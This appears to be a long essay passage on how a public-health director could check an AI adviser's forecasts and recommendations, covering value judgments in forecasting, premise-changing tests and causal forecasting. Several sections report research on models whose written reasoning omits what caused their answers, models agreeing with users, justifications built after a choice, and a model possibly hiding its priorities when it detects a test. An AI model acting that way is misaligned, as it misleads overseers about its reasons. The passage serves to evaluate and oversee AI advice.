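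The forecast "3% will resign" could mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of the authority's 10,000 workers are nurses. If people in every job leave at the same rate, the homes lose 30 nurses. If all 300 who leave are nurses, the homes lose 30% of their nurses. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but many more residents would probably die in the second. The director cares about resignations mainly because understaffing kills people, so a forecast of those deaths matters most. But deaths from understaffing are much harder to identify than resignations, which makes it tempting to forecast resignations instead. Developers of health algorithms faced a similar temptation, since insurance records contain exact costs but no exact measure of health.

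### How sure is sure enough

Even with the right quantity and a clear definition, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to assert that 3% will resign. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that this decision always involves values. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

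Suppose the system gives 3% as the most likely resignation rate, with a 15% chance that the rate will pass the break-even point of 6%. A caterer deciding how many staff lunches to order can safely accept "3% will resign". The authority perhaps shouldn't, because an error would harm residents.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists can report a hypothesis's probability instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let each user decide what to do. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The same probability might be high enough to justify injecting pet monkeys but not children, so a single verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would not suit both the doctor and the vet. Similarly, the system can report the 15% chance and let the caterer and the authority draw different conclusions.

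Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, which requires another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the difficulties facing his view "may be fatal". Douglas revives Rudner's point in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and writes that, to her knowledge, his critics never addressed it, although Jeffrey had.

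Douglas's more practical argument is about choices scientists make before they calculate any probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides and disagreed about how common liver cancer was. A scientist who calls an ambiguous slide cancerous risks making dioxin look too dangerous, which leads to needless regulation, while one who calls it healthy risks making dioxin look too safe. Douglas thinks scientists have to weigh these errors against each other when they label the slide.

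The forecast of resignations depends on similar choices. Someone, or some part of the system, has to decide which earlier employers resemble this one and whether a worker who retires a week before the deadline counts as a resignation. If the evidence doesn't settle these questions, a cautious analyst might lean towards a higher figure because an unexpected wave of resignations would endanger residents, while another might lean towards a lower one because dropping a good requirement would also lead to deaths. Both could then follow Jeffrey's advice and honestly report different probabilities.

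Douglas doesn't think values should replace evidence. Wanting few workers to resign is no reason to believe that few will. She thinks that if scientists state the values behind their choices, other people can more easily find the source of a disagreement. The director can go further and ask the system to repeat the forecast with the opposite choices. If the figure rises only from 3% to 4%, it is still well below 6%, and the choices probably don't affect the verdict.

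The director can also check the payroll later to see how many workers left, whereas nobody could later look up which of the ambiguous rat liver slides really showed cancer. If a system habitually overestimates out of caution, its forecasts will be too high on average, and anyone who compares them with the outcomes can correct for this. Douglas's argument is therefore strongest where no later outcome will show who was right.

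### Whether language models keep facts apart from morality

The problems described so far come from the claims themselves, and a careful human adviser would face them too. A language model might add another if its moral judgments affect its answers to questions that aren't about morality.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested about 30 models for this kind of leak. They took 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very good to very bad, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while the correlation for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29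 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages in a drought.

The researchers found a similar effect on prices. They added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a cheap or expensive watch worn by a nurse at the kidney donation, and asked for ratings of economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings followed the morality of the act (a correlation of 0.73) much more closely than the object's retail price. When the researchers reversed the part of the model's internal activity that tracks morality, its ratings moved closer to the real prices. They didn't ask people to rate the prices, so it isn't clear how much better people would have done.

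The influence ran only from moral judgments to other answers. The models' moral ratings stayed very close to people's, whatever the grammar or the price. This direction is worrying for a director who wants only facts, because it suggests that a model could judge a policy's morality quite sensibly and that this judgment could still distort its other answers.

Cho and colleagues didn't test any forecasts, so their study doesn't show whether this confusion distorts them. They found no such confusion in the answers of the large closed models, though smaller models from the same companies showed some. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with morality. A health authority would presumably use a large model, and the best of those are now newer than any in the study. The results therefore give the director a reason to test for the problem, but only weak evidence that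 it would occur.

A model can also use the same internal parts for different kinds of judgment without mixing them up. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 fairly small open models. In each model, they located the attention heads (components that carry information forward from earlier words) that most influenced its moral answers. These heads mattered about as much when the model judged prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Yet when the researchers asked which of these standards was at stake, the models favoured the human annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time.

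Telling a model to leave morality out of its answer may therefore not be enough, and publishing a definition wouldn't help if the model failed to follow it. The director could borrow the design of the price experiment and have the system forecast resignations under the same requirement several times, changing only morally loaded details that shouldn't affect the number, such as whether the board's chairman is generous or dishonest. If the forecast changes with these details, the director shouldn't rely on it. The director would need a separate test to find out whether the system adjusts its forecasts to fit a verdict it has already reached.

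### Fixing the question before the answer

For the care homes, a usable question might be "Of the 10,000 care workers on the payroll when the authority announces the requirement, how many more will have left six months later than would have left without it?" It would also state that early retirements and dismissals for refusing the vaccine count as leaving. The system would answer with a range of probabilities and list the main choices it made where the evidence was unclear.

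The board should settle the wording, because choosing what to count takes value judgments. It should do this before it sees a forecast, or its members will be tempted to pick the definition that suits their side. They needn't agree on a single question. The workers' union might ask how many of the people who leave will say in a survey that they wanted to stay, while residents' families might ask how many hours of night nursing the homes will lose. Each group can check the answer to the other's question without agreeing that the question was the right one to ask.

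Disclosure has limits when the adviser is a language model. An analyst can usually explain why she counted the early retirements, but a model's forecast also depends on its training data and on what its developers rewarded, and nobody can list every choice that went into those. If the developers taught a model to be cautious about anything medical, its forecasts for the care homes may tend to be too high, and its stated reasons may not include this caution. The director would have to find that out by comparing the model's past forecasts with what happened.

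## Whether the stated facts produce the verdict

Suppose the director checks the forecast of 300 resignations and finds it accurate. This supports the advice only if the advice depends on the forecast. The system might have favoured compulsory vaccination for some other reason, such as a general approval of medical precautions, and then produced figures to match. The advice would then have been the same with different figures, and their accuracy would be little evidence of how well the system had judged the case.

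### One verdict from different premises

The system's score was 20 − 5 − 10 = +5, where the 5 subtracted is deaths from understaffing and the 10 is the pressure on 1,000 workers, weighted at 0.01 each. A second system could predict 10 deaths and use a weight of 0.005, for a score of 20 − 10 − 5, which is also +5. A director who saw only the two verdicts couldn't tell that the second system predicted twice as many deaths from understaffing and gave pressure half the weight.

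Asking about more cases would help tell these two systems apart. If 1,800 workers were reluctant and the deaths stayed the same, the first system would score the requirement at −3 and the second at +1, so they would disagree. But in general, no number of verdicts is enough to identify the probabilities and values behind them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane set out the reason in 1990. Decision theory explains a choice by the probabilities someone gives to possible states of the world and the utilities (values) they give to outcomes in each state. If the utility of an outcome can depend on the state in which it happens, infinitely many combinations of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choices.

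For example, suppose the authority has to choose a staffing plan for the winter. Each plan would save x lives if there is a flu outbreak and y lives if there isn't. One adviser thinks an outbreak is 10% likely and counts every life as 1, so a plan scores

0.1x + 0.9y

Another adviser thinks an outbreak is 20% likely, but counts a life saved in an outbreak as 0.5 and a life saved in an ordinary winter as 1.125. A plan then scores

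(0.2 × 0.5)x + (0.8 × 1.125)y = 0.1x + 0.9y

The two advisers will rank every plan identically, although one thinks an outbreak is twice as likely as the other does. Anyone can build more such advisers by raising the probability of a state and lowering the value of every outcome in it by the same factor.

The usual solution is to assume that an outcome is equally valuable in every state. If a life counts the same with or without flu, the second adviser's values are ruled out and only the first adviser's probabilities fit the choices. The assumption seems right for lives, but the choices can't confirm it, and it is false for some goods. Most people would value a large sum of money less if they were too ill to spend it.

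Another solution is for the board to set the values itself. Suppose it tells the system how much weight to put on pressure, and the system switches from recommending the requirement to opposing it when the weight rises above 0.015. If the system is applying the weight as instructed, its estimate must be that the requirement saves a net 15 lives for every 1,000 reluctant workers. The board still wouldn't know whether the system had estimated 20 lives saved and 5 lost, or 25 saved and 10 lost.

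### Goals and planning errors

The flu example assumes that the advisers choose sensibly given their beliefs and values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They ask whether an AI system could work out what a person wants if it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation. They describe the person as a goal plus a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is that a planner could ignore the goal and produce the observed behaviour anyway.

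The same holds for an AI adviser. It might recommend compulsory vaccination because its goal is to protect residents and it plans well, or because its goal is to harm them and it plans so badly that it chooses a measure that saves them.

The second explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the incompetent villain is about as simple as the competent protector. One of the simplest explanations is a perfectly rational agent whose only goal is to do exactly what it does. A realistic account of a person would be longer, since it would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will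 pay for wine. This last part of the argument is informal, and the whole result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

Yet people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that an AI system would need them too. A director who reads an AI system's explanation also makes such an assumption by taking it as a sincere answer to the question. The explanation can't establish its own sincerity, because it is only more behaviour to interpret.

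The director can raise the number of workers expected to resign and ask again to see whether the recommendation changes. This tests only the system's behaviour, so the director doesn't need to prove what the system believes or wants, which may never be possible.

### What people's views depend on

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, asked 500 people in Northern California whether their attitude toward the death penalty would change if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong. Respondents indicated that it wouldn't. In the sample, 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and the rest were undecided, and they generally knew little about the relevant facts. Because respondents also tended to endorse every reason on their own side, Ellsworth and Ross suggested that the attitude came before the reasons and might be an emotional expression of ideological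 identity.

People may be bad at predicting how they would react to evidence, and this was one survey in one region. But recent polling also shows that many supporters of the death penalty don't rely on deterrence. Oliphant and Cerda (2026) report in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* that 66% of 3,554 American adults favour the death penalty for murder, while 39% think it deters serious crime. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Supporters of the death penalty think it is morally justified*, shows that half of supporters think it deters, compared with 17% of opponents. Even a perfect study showing no deterrent effect would not contradict anything the other half of supporters believe.

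The difference between 50% and 17% may arise because believing in deterrence leads people to support the death penalty, or because supporting it leads them to believe in deterrence. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found evidence of the second. They first asked participants about versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save others, and then about real policies such as capital punishment. In both studies, the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that this tendency was greater among people who had strong moral convictions and thought they were well informed.

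Those correlations alone don't show whether the moral judgments or the factual beliefs came first. In a third study, Liu and Ditto had people read essays arguing that capital punishment is inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays gave no information about its consequences, but they changed what readers believed about its costs and benefits. So the moral judgments produced some of the factual beliefs. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call this process "factualization", meaning constructing factual-sounding justifications for moral evaluations.

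People don't always think this is a mistake. In the three studies in Cusimano and Lombrozo's *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, participants treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support. Loyalty, for example, might count as a reason to believe a friend is innocent of a crime.

Moral views also affect how people assess new evidence. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who recruited 24 students in favour of capital punishment and 24 against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. One study compared murder rates in different states, and the other compared rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half the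 students, the experimenters swapped the two studies' results. Students rated the study that agreed with them as better, whichever method it used. One supporter praised the careful selection of states when the comparison favoured deterrence, while another complained of flaws in the selection when it didn't.

MacCoun considers the evidence for this bias strong, at least among people with extreme views. He finds only weak evidence for the more famous claim that reading mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. He also notes that some of what looks like bias is defensible. A person who already has good evidence for deterrence ought to be more suspicious of a study that finds no deterrent effect. Similarly, a director who notices that an AI system's forecasts tend to favour its recommendations hasn't yet shown that it made a mistake, because an adviser that bases its recommendations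 on its forecasts would show the same pattern.

### The reasons language models give

Language models learn from human writing, so they might also have learned to fit facts to verdicts. They usually give reasons for their answers, and many write out their reasoning first, but the evidence is that these explanations don't reliably describe what determined the answer. The explanations therefore don't settle whether the stated facts produced the verdict.

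In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They then looked at cases where a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, so the hint had very probably changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the questions tested knowledge, not morality. Still, anyone who read the reasoning would usually have missed what caused the answer.

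*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons that models give for moral choices. The researchers wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it can save only one of two groups. The groups had one to five people and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. The researchers asked models for their reasoning either before or after the choice. They then had another model sort the reasons into 16 types, half about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and half about duties or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable.

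When models chose first and explained afterwards, about 62% of their reasons concerned outcomes, compared with about 53% when they reasoned first. (The paper describes the reasoning done before a choice as mainly duty-based, but its averages show almost equal shares of duty-based and outcome-based reasons.) On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.64 when they chose first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. So models that chose first cited outcomes more often but saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suspect that these models chose by associations learned in training and then built a justification.

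That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. Because the choices differed, the later reasons might have been honest explanations of different choices. The researchers also found that reasons given beforehand better predicted how often a model saved the larger group. But they were comparing models with each other, so this finding doesn't show that a particular reason produced a particular choice. It does give the director a modest reason to ask for the reasoning before the verdict.

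Changing the size of the groups is a more direct test, because it changes a factual premise. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 0.58 even when it reasoned first, and a model whose choices didn't depend on the numbers would score about 0.5. If Llama had given the number of lives as its reason, the director should have doubted that explanation. Qwen 3 32B scored 1.00 with its reasoning mode on, so the number of lives clearly affected its choices.

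### Changing a premise and asking again

The director can run a similar test on the care-home advice. It would be awkward with a human adviser, who would remember having recommended the requirement and might want to seem consistent. A language model starts a new session with no memory of the last one, as long as the director turns off any feature that carries information over. The test has four steps:

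1. Ask for the recommendation together with the forecasts and weights behind it, and calculate the break-even point. For resignations, this is 600.
2. In new sessions, give the system the same background information but ask only how many workers will leave. Don't mention the moral question. Repeat this perhaps 20 times, since the answers will vary, and compare them with the original 300.
3. In further new sessions, ask the original moral question, but state the number of resignations as an established fact. Try 300, 500, 550, 650, 700 and 900, with 20 sessions for each, and change nothing else.
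4. Repeat the original question with an irrelevant change, such as a different name for the authority, to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

The second step tests whether the system adjusts its forecast to fit its verdict. If the separate forecasts also centre on 300, the moral question probably isn't distorting the system's forecast. If they centre on 700, the system may have lowered its figure to support the requirement, since at 700 its own calculation would count against the requirement.

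The director can make this step more sensitive by borrowing a method from Liu and Ditto. Before asking for the forecast, the director would show the system an essay arguing that compulsory vaccination is inherently right or one arguing that it is inherently wrong. Neither essay would contain facts about the policy's effects, so the forecasts should be the same. The director could also use the design of Lord, Ross and Lepper by describing two invented studies of earlier vaccination rules, swapping their results, and checking whether the system's opinion of their methods changes.

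The third step tests whether the verdict depends on the forecast. The main possible results are:

| What happens as stated resignations rise | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The verdict changes at about 600 | It depends on resignations roughly as the sum implies |
| The verdict changes at about 900 | It depends on resignations, but the sum misstates how |
| The verdict changes at different points in different sessions | The system has no stable weights |
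| The verdict never changes | Something other than resignations is enough to produce it |

If the verdict changes at about 600 resignations, the forecast is worth checking, because the system would give different advice if the number turned out to be 700. If the verdict stays the same even at several thousand, there is no point in paying for a survey of workers to check this system's advice. The director could next tell the system that vaccination would prevent no deaths. If it still recommended the requirement, it might be relying on a duty, such as carers' duty to take every precaution for the people in their care. The board could reasonably accept that duty, but it would be accepting a value premise missing from the original advice.

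A change at 900 resignations needs more investigation because it has at least two explanations. The system may be using a weight of 0.005 on pressure instead of the stated weight, which gives 20 − 15 − 5 = 0. Or it may be using the stated weight but assuming that it takes 90 resignations to cause a death, not 60, which gives 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. The two systems raised the same problem, because a difference in the forecast can offset a difference in the weight.

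The director can tell them apart by changing a second premise. Suppose the director tells the system that vaccination will prevent 20 deaths and that agency nurses will fill every vacancy, so nobody will die from understaffing. The only remaining harm is pressure on workers, and the director can vary how many are reluctant. With a weight of 0.01 per reluctant worker, the verdict should change at 2,000 workers, and with a weight of 0.005 it should change at 4,000. If it doesn't change at any number, the system may not treat small burdens as adding up to a death, in which case the sum didn't accurately describe its reasons.

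### How the test can mislead

Changing a premise can alter more than the director intended. If the director states that 900 workers will resign, the system may infer that they feel unusually strongly about the vaccine and so give more weight to the pressure on them. The verdict would then change earlier than expected, even though the system's values had not changed. Stating how many workers are reluctant, and how strongly they object, makes this less likely. The system may also reject a highly implausible premise, so moderate changes near the break-even point are more informative than extreme ones.

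The wording can also reveal which answer the questioner wants. "Assume that 900 workers will resign" sounds like an objection, and language models tend to agree with their users. A model that was only agreeing with the user would change its verdict at 900, and a careless director would conclude that it had weighed the resignations. The 500 and 550 cases help prevent this mistake because they sound almost as alarming as 650, but the sum still supports the requirement. A model that changes its verdict at 500 is probably responding to the tone of the question.

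A verdict can also have two reasons that are each sufficient on their own. Suppose the system would recommend the requirement because it saves lives, and would also recommend it because a new law obliges care homes to vaccinate their staff. Changing only one of these facts will not change the verdict, because the other reason remains. After testing each fact separately, the director might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The director has to remove both at once to see their effect.

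A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the stated facts. Samway and colleagues cite evidence that even replacing spaces with line breaks in a question can noticeably change a model's answers. If an irrelevant change reverses the verdict in 4 sessions out of 20, a similar rate of reversals after raising resignations from 300 to 500 is no reason to think the extra 200 affected the verdict. They also warn that a model could hide its real priorities if it detected signs of a test. Six versions of one question with rising numbers would look like a test if they appeared in the same session. Using separate sessions helps, though a single odd question might still reveal the purpose.

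Even a clean result doesn't prove that the system based its original recommendation on the original sum. It may have reached its first verdict in some other way and done the arithmetic properly only when the director supplied a number. For most purposes this doesn't matter much, because if the system's advice reliably responds to the number of resignations, a director who learns the true number can enter it and get better advice.

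A director who follows the Denver procedure can skip the third step, because the decision doesn't use the system's verdict. The second step is still necessary, because a forecast the system adjusted to suit a verdict would also distort the board's sum.

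## Which predictions can be checked

Suppose the forecast of 300 resignations passes these tests, so the verdict depends on it and the system didn't adjust it to fit. The director still has to find out whether it is true. The board asked how many more workers would leave because of the requirement. After six months the payroll might show that 800 workers have left, but it can't show how many would have left anyway. If 500 would have, the forecast was exactly right. If only 100 would have, the requirement made 700 workers leave, and the advice was wrong.

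The forecast of 20 prevented deaths is harder still, since nobody can count deaths that didn't happen.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast, P(Y), is the probability of an outcome Y, such as more than 800 workers leaving by the summer. A conditional forecast, P(Y|A), is the probability of Y in cases where a condition A turns out to hold. A causal forecast, P(Y|do A), is the probability of Y if someone carried out A and left other causes as they were. Advice about what to do needs a causal forecast, because the director wants to know what the requirement would change.

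Conditional and causal forecasts can differ greatly. Among many authorities like this one, half might face a severe winter and half a mild one. Authorities tend to act when things look bad, so most of those that adopt the requirement would already be in trouble.

| Winter | Deaths without the requirement | Deaths with it | Share of authorities adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 300 | 270 | 80% |
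| Mild | 100 | 90 | 20% |

Four in five of the adopters face a severe winter, so they average 0.8 × 270 + 0.2 × 90 = 234 deaths. The others average 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140. The requirement prevents a tenth of the deaths in either kind of winter, but a director who read these perfect conditional forecasts as effects would conclude that it kills 94 residents. The average would be 200 deaths if no authority adopted the requirement and 180 if every authority did.

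*Introducing Decision Forecasts* (September 2026), a post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes a case of this kind. The writer posed as a senior policymaker and asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model answered 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. If the difference were an effect of the pause, the pause would make such an event nearly eight times as likely.

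The model estimated a 1.5% chance of a pause. Its reasoning was that a government so keen on AI would pass one only after some great shock, so a world with a pause was probably one where something terrible was already happening. FutureSearch considers the answer good but thinks it addresses the wrong question.

FutureSearch calls its remedy a decision forecast. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. FutureSearch says this works only if a specific person is deciding, supplies the background, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. Otherwise the forecaster starts to reason about how the decision might come about. Grantmaking fits these conditions well, but the care-home case fits less well because a board would make the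 decision and could repeal the requirement a month later. FutureSearch didn't apply the remedy to the pause.

The instructions probably help, but the company's evidence is that the forecaster's reasoning reads like a good human adviser's and that it has a track record. A track record on ordinary questions wouldn't show that the forecaster's answers to causal questions are right.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes another approach, which builds a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the example above, the director would ask about severe and mild winters separately, get 270 against 300 for a severe winter and 90 against 100 for a mild one, and average across the two winters to recover the true figures of 180 and 200. With ten yes-or-no factors, there would be 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is impractical for a human forecaster but easy for an AI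 system. The method works only if the list of factors includes everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and a director can rarely be sure of that. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works.

### Only one option has an outcome

These methods are all hard to test because only one option ever happens. If a pause has a 1.5% chance of happening, there is a 98.5% chance that nobody will ever be able to score the 62% prediction. Hanson's betting markets have to cancel half their trades for the same reason. Even if the pause happened, a tester could not compare the outcome with what would have happened without it.

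Bail decisions show how badly a decision can distort the record used to check the predictions behind it. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) examined whether an algorithm would predict this better than judges do. But their data on who returned covered only the defendants whom judges had released, because nobody knows whether those held in jail would have returned.

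Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical paperwork. The judge releases the 600 who seem calm and sober in court, and 60 of them fail to return. An algorithm that uses only the paperwork predicts a 10% failure rate for all 1,000. That matches the result for the 600, but the judge may have had good reason to jail the other 400, whose failure rate if released could be 10% or 40%. If the court trusts the algorithm because of that match and releases everyone, more than 10% could fail to return.

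Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that many judges set bail instead of simply choosing jail or release, so whether anyone sees the outcome also depends on whether the defendant can pay. The problem also arises well outside criminal justice. Banks, for example, don't learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

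An AI adviser's record has the same gap if people follow its advice. Suppose a system approves 30 policies and opposes 20, and authorities do as it recommends. A tester can check the outcomes of only the 30 policies that were adopted. Even if half of the policies it opposed would have saved lives, its record would look no worse.

### Randomized trials and natural experiments

The best remedy is a randomized trial. Suppose the authority runs 100 homes with 100 workers each and imposes the requirement in 50 homes chosen at random. Six months later, 8% of workers have left those homes and 5% have left the others. Because the homes were chosen at random, the difference of 3 percentage points is probably the requirement's effect, and it matches the forecast of 300 resignations in 10,000. Chance could shift the difference by about a point in either direction, or somewhat more if colleagues tend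 to leave together. The director can still be fairly confident that the effect is below the break-even point of 6%.

The trial may overstate resignations, because reluctant workers can move to a home without the requirement, which they couldn't do if every home had it. Anyone who thinks the requirement violates workers' rights will presumably object to the trial as well. Some policies can't be tested this way because they would apply to the whole country at once, such as a pause on AI training imposed by Congress. Where trials do exist, though, a tester can score an AI system's causal forecasts directly by asking it to predict results it hasn't seen.

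A less risky method is to randomize only between options that the system scores as nearly equal. If it scores the requirement at +1 and doing nothing at 0, deciding by coin toss would lose half a life on average, by its own estimate. Over many such decisions, a tester would learn how both kinds of option turn out. A court could do the same with borderline defendants. But this tests the system only on close calls, and its worst mistakes may be in cases where its advice is confident. If it scores a good policy at −20, it will estimate that a coin toss would lose 10 lives on average, and few boards would agree to that. Boards might accept going against confident advice in one randomly chosen case out of 50. This would be slow, but it would eventually expose a system that was wrongly opposing good policies.

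Sometimes researchers can use random assignment that already exists. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 60 fail to return. A more lenient judge gets a similar group of 1,000 and releases 800, of whom 96 fail to return. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have, the extra 200 defendants account for the extra 36 failures, a rate of 18%. An algorithm that predicted 10% for those 200 was wrong, even though its predictions matched the outcomes for the defendants the strict judge released.

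This still reveals nothing about the 200 defendants whom both judges would jail. Statisticians can fill in missing outcomes, but as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out, all their methods depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. Natural experiments also aren't always available. The director may not find a region where a court ruling delayed a similar requirement in some homes but not in others.

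### Replaying a simulated world

In a computer game, a tester can load a saved position, change one thing, and see what happens. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight. They stop a game at turn 60 and give a forecaster a written report on it, with questions such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Then they let the game continue and score the answers. For causal questions, they copy the saved game, make a change and play on from there. They have tried switching one civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold.

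Yes-or-no questions are scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the ordinary questions, nine models averaged between 0.220 and 0.313, so some did worse than if they had always answered 50%. Models that did well also tended to do well on a benchmark of real events, but the correlation was moderate (0.43).

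When the researchers told the models about a change to the game, all nine models' forecasts moved slightly closer to what happened in the changed world. In a further check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a meaningless condition and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reacted to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is a bad score, so the check doesn't show that the model predicted the effects of the change well.

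All the models in the study are now out of date, and Lee and colleagues describe the causal part as a demonstration. The more lasting question is whether skill at Freeciv is evidence of skill at predicting what happens in care homes. Unlike care workers, who may resent being vaccinated, the game's opponents follow fixed rules. Alexander suggests that accuracy might drop by a similar amount from plain to causal questions in both settings, even though the real world is harder to forecast overall. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Building a simulated care home wouldn't avoid the problem, because the number of simulated resignations would depend on its programmers' assumptions about workers.

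### Accurate forecasts and inaccurate effects

Causal forecasts are hard to score, but scores on plain forecasts are not a reliable substitute. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) found, in a test on shop prices, that a system can do well on plain forecasts without understanding causes.

Shops often cut prices when they expect demand to be high. Past records therefore show low prices alongside high sales, partly because low prices attract customers and partly because customers were coming anyway. A model that learns from the records will credit the price with both. In the simplest version, the model learns this slope:

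β − δ × Var(ξ) / Var(log p)

Here β is the true effect of price on sales, ξ is demand missing from the records, δ is how strongly the shop cuts prices in response to that demand, and the fraction is the variance of the hidden demand divided by the variance of prices. Suppose a 1% price rise reduces sales by 2%, so β is −2. If δ is 0.5 and the two variances are equal, the model learns −2.5. It will forecast sales well as long as the shop keeps setting prices the same way. But it will overestimate how many sales the shop would lose by raising prices, and more records of the same kind won't correct the error.

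The researchers tested several pretrained forecasting models on simulated sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, for which they could calculate the true effect of raising or lowering any price by 10%. As the models received more data, their sales forecasts generally improved but their estimates of the price effect didn't. When the researchers removed the link between prices and hidden demand, more data generally improved both. A model trained specifically on cause and effect did no better than the ordinary forecasting models.

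Economists' usual remedy is an instrument, something that shifts prices for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a supplier's costs. It works like the random assignment of judges. Most of the models estimated the price effect more accurately when given suitably processed instruments, but all of them did worse when given the raw instruments. One model, TabPFN, forecast sales slightly better with the raw instruments than without any, but its error on the price effect doubled from 0.094 to 0.193. Predicting that price changes have no effect would have given an error of 0.144. A tester who chose between the two versions by forecast accuracy would have picked the worse one for setting prices.

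Hong and colleagues couldn't know the true effect of a price change in real sales records, so they checked only whether models predicted lower sales after a 10% price rise. The most accurate forecaster of cracker sales and the most accurate one for cereal sales each failed this check about 16% of the time. An econometric method that used instrumental variables forecast sales less accurately but predicted lower sales every time.

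None of these models was a chatbot. A language model can at least reason about why prices were low, as Claude Opus 5 reasoned about why a pause would pass. But any forecaster that learns from what people chose to do faces the same statistical problem. An AI system could predict staff turnover across hundreds of care homes very accurately and still be wrong about how much a vaccination requirement would increase it.

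Forecasters can also get a total wrong and the difference between options right. In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts of five American statistics, each conditional on whether Donald Trump won that year's election. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, a post by a member of its staff, compares the forecasts for 2022 with the results. Forecasters had expected 100,000 to 300,000 deaths from Covid, and there were about 750,000. The error was about 13 times as large as the difference they had predicted between a Trump win and a Trump loss. The post suggests that a difference smaller than the usual error is probably noise. That is a sensible warning, but errors that affect both forecasts can cancel out. Forecasters who failed to foresee new variants would have underestimated deaths under either president, and could still have been right about the difference. A tester who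 cares about effects has to score the predicted differences between options, because accuracy about totals is a poor guide to accuracy about differences.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

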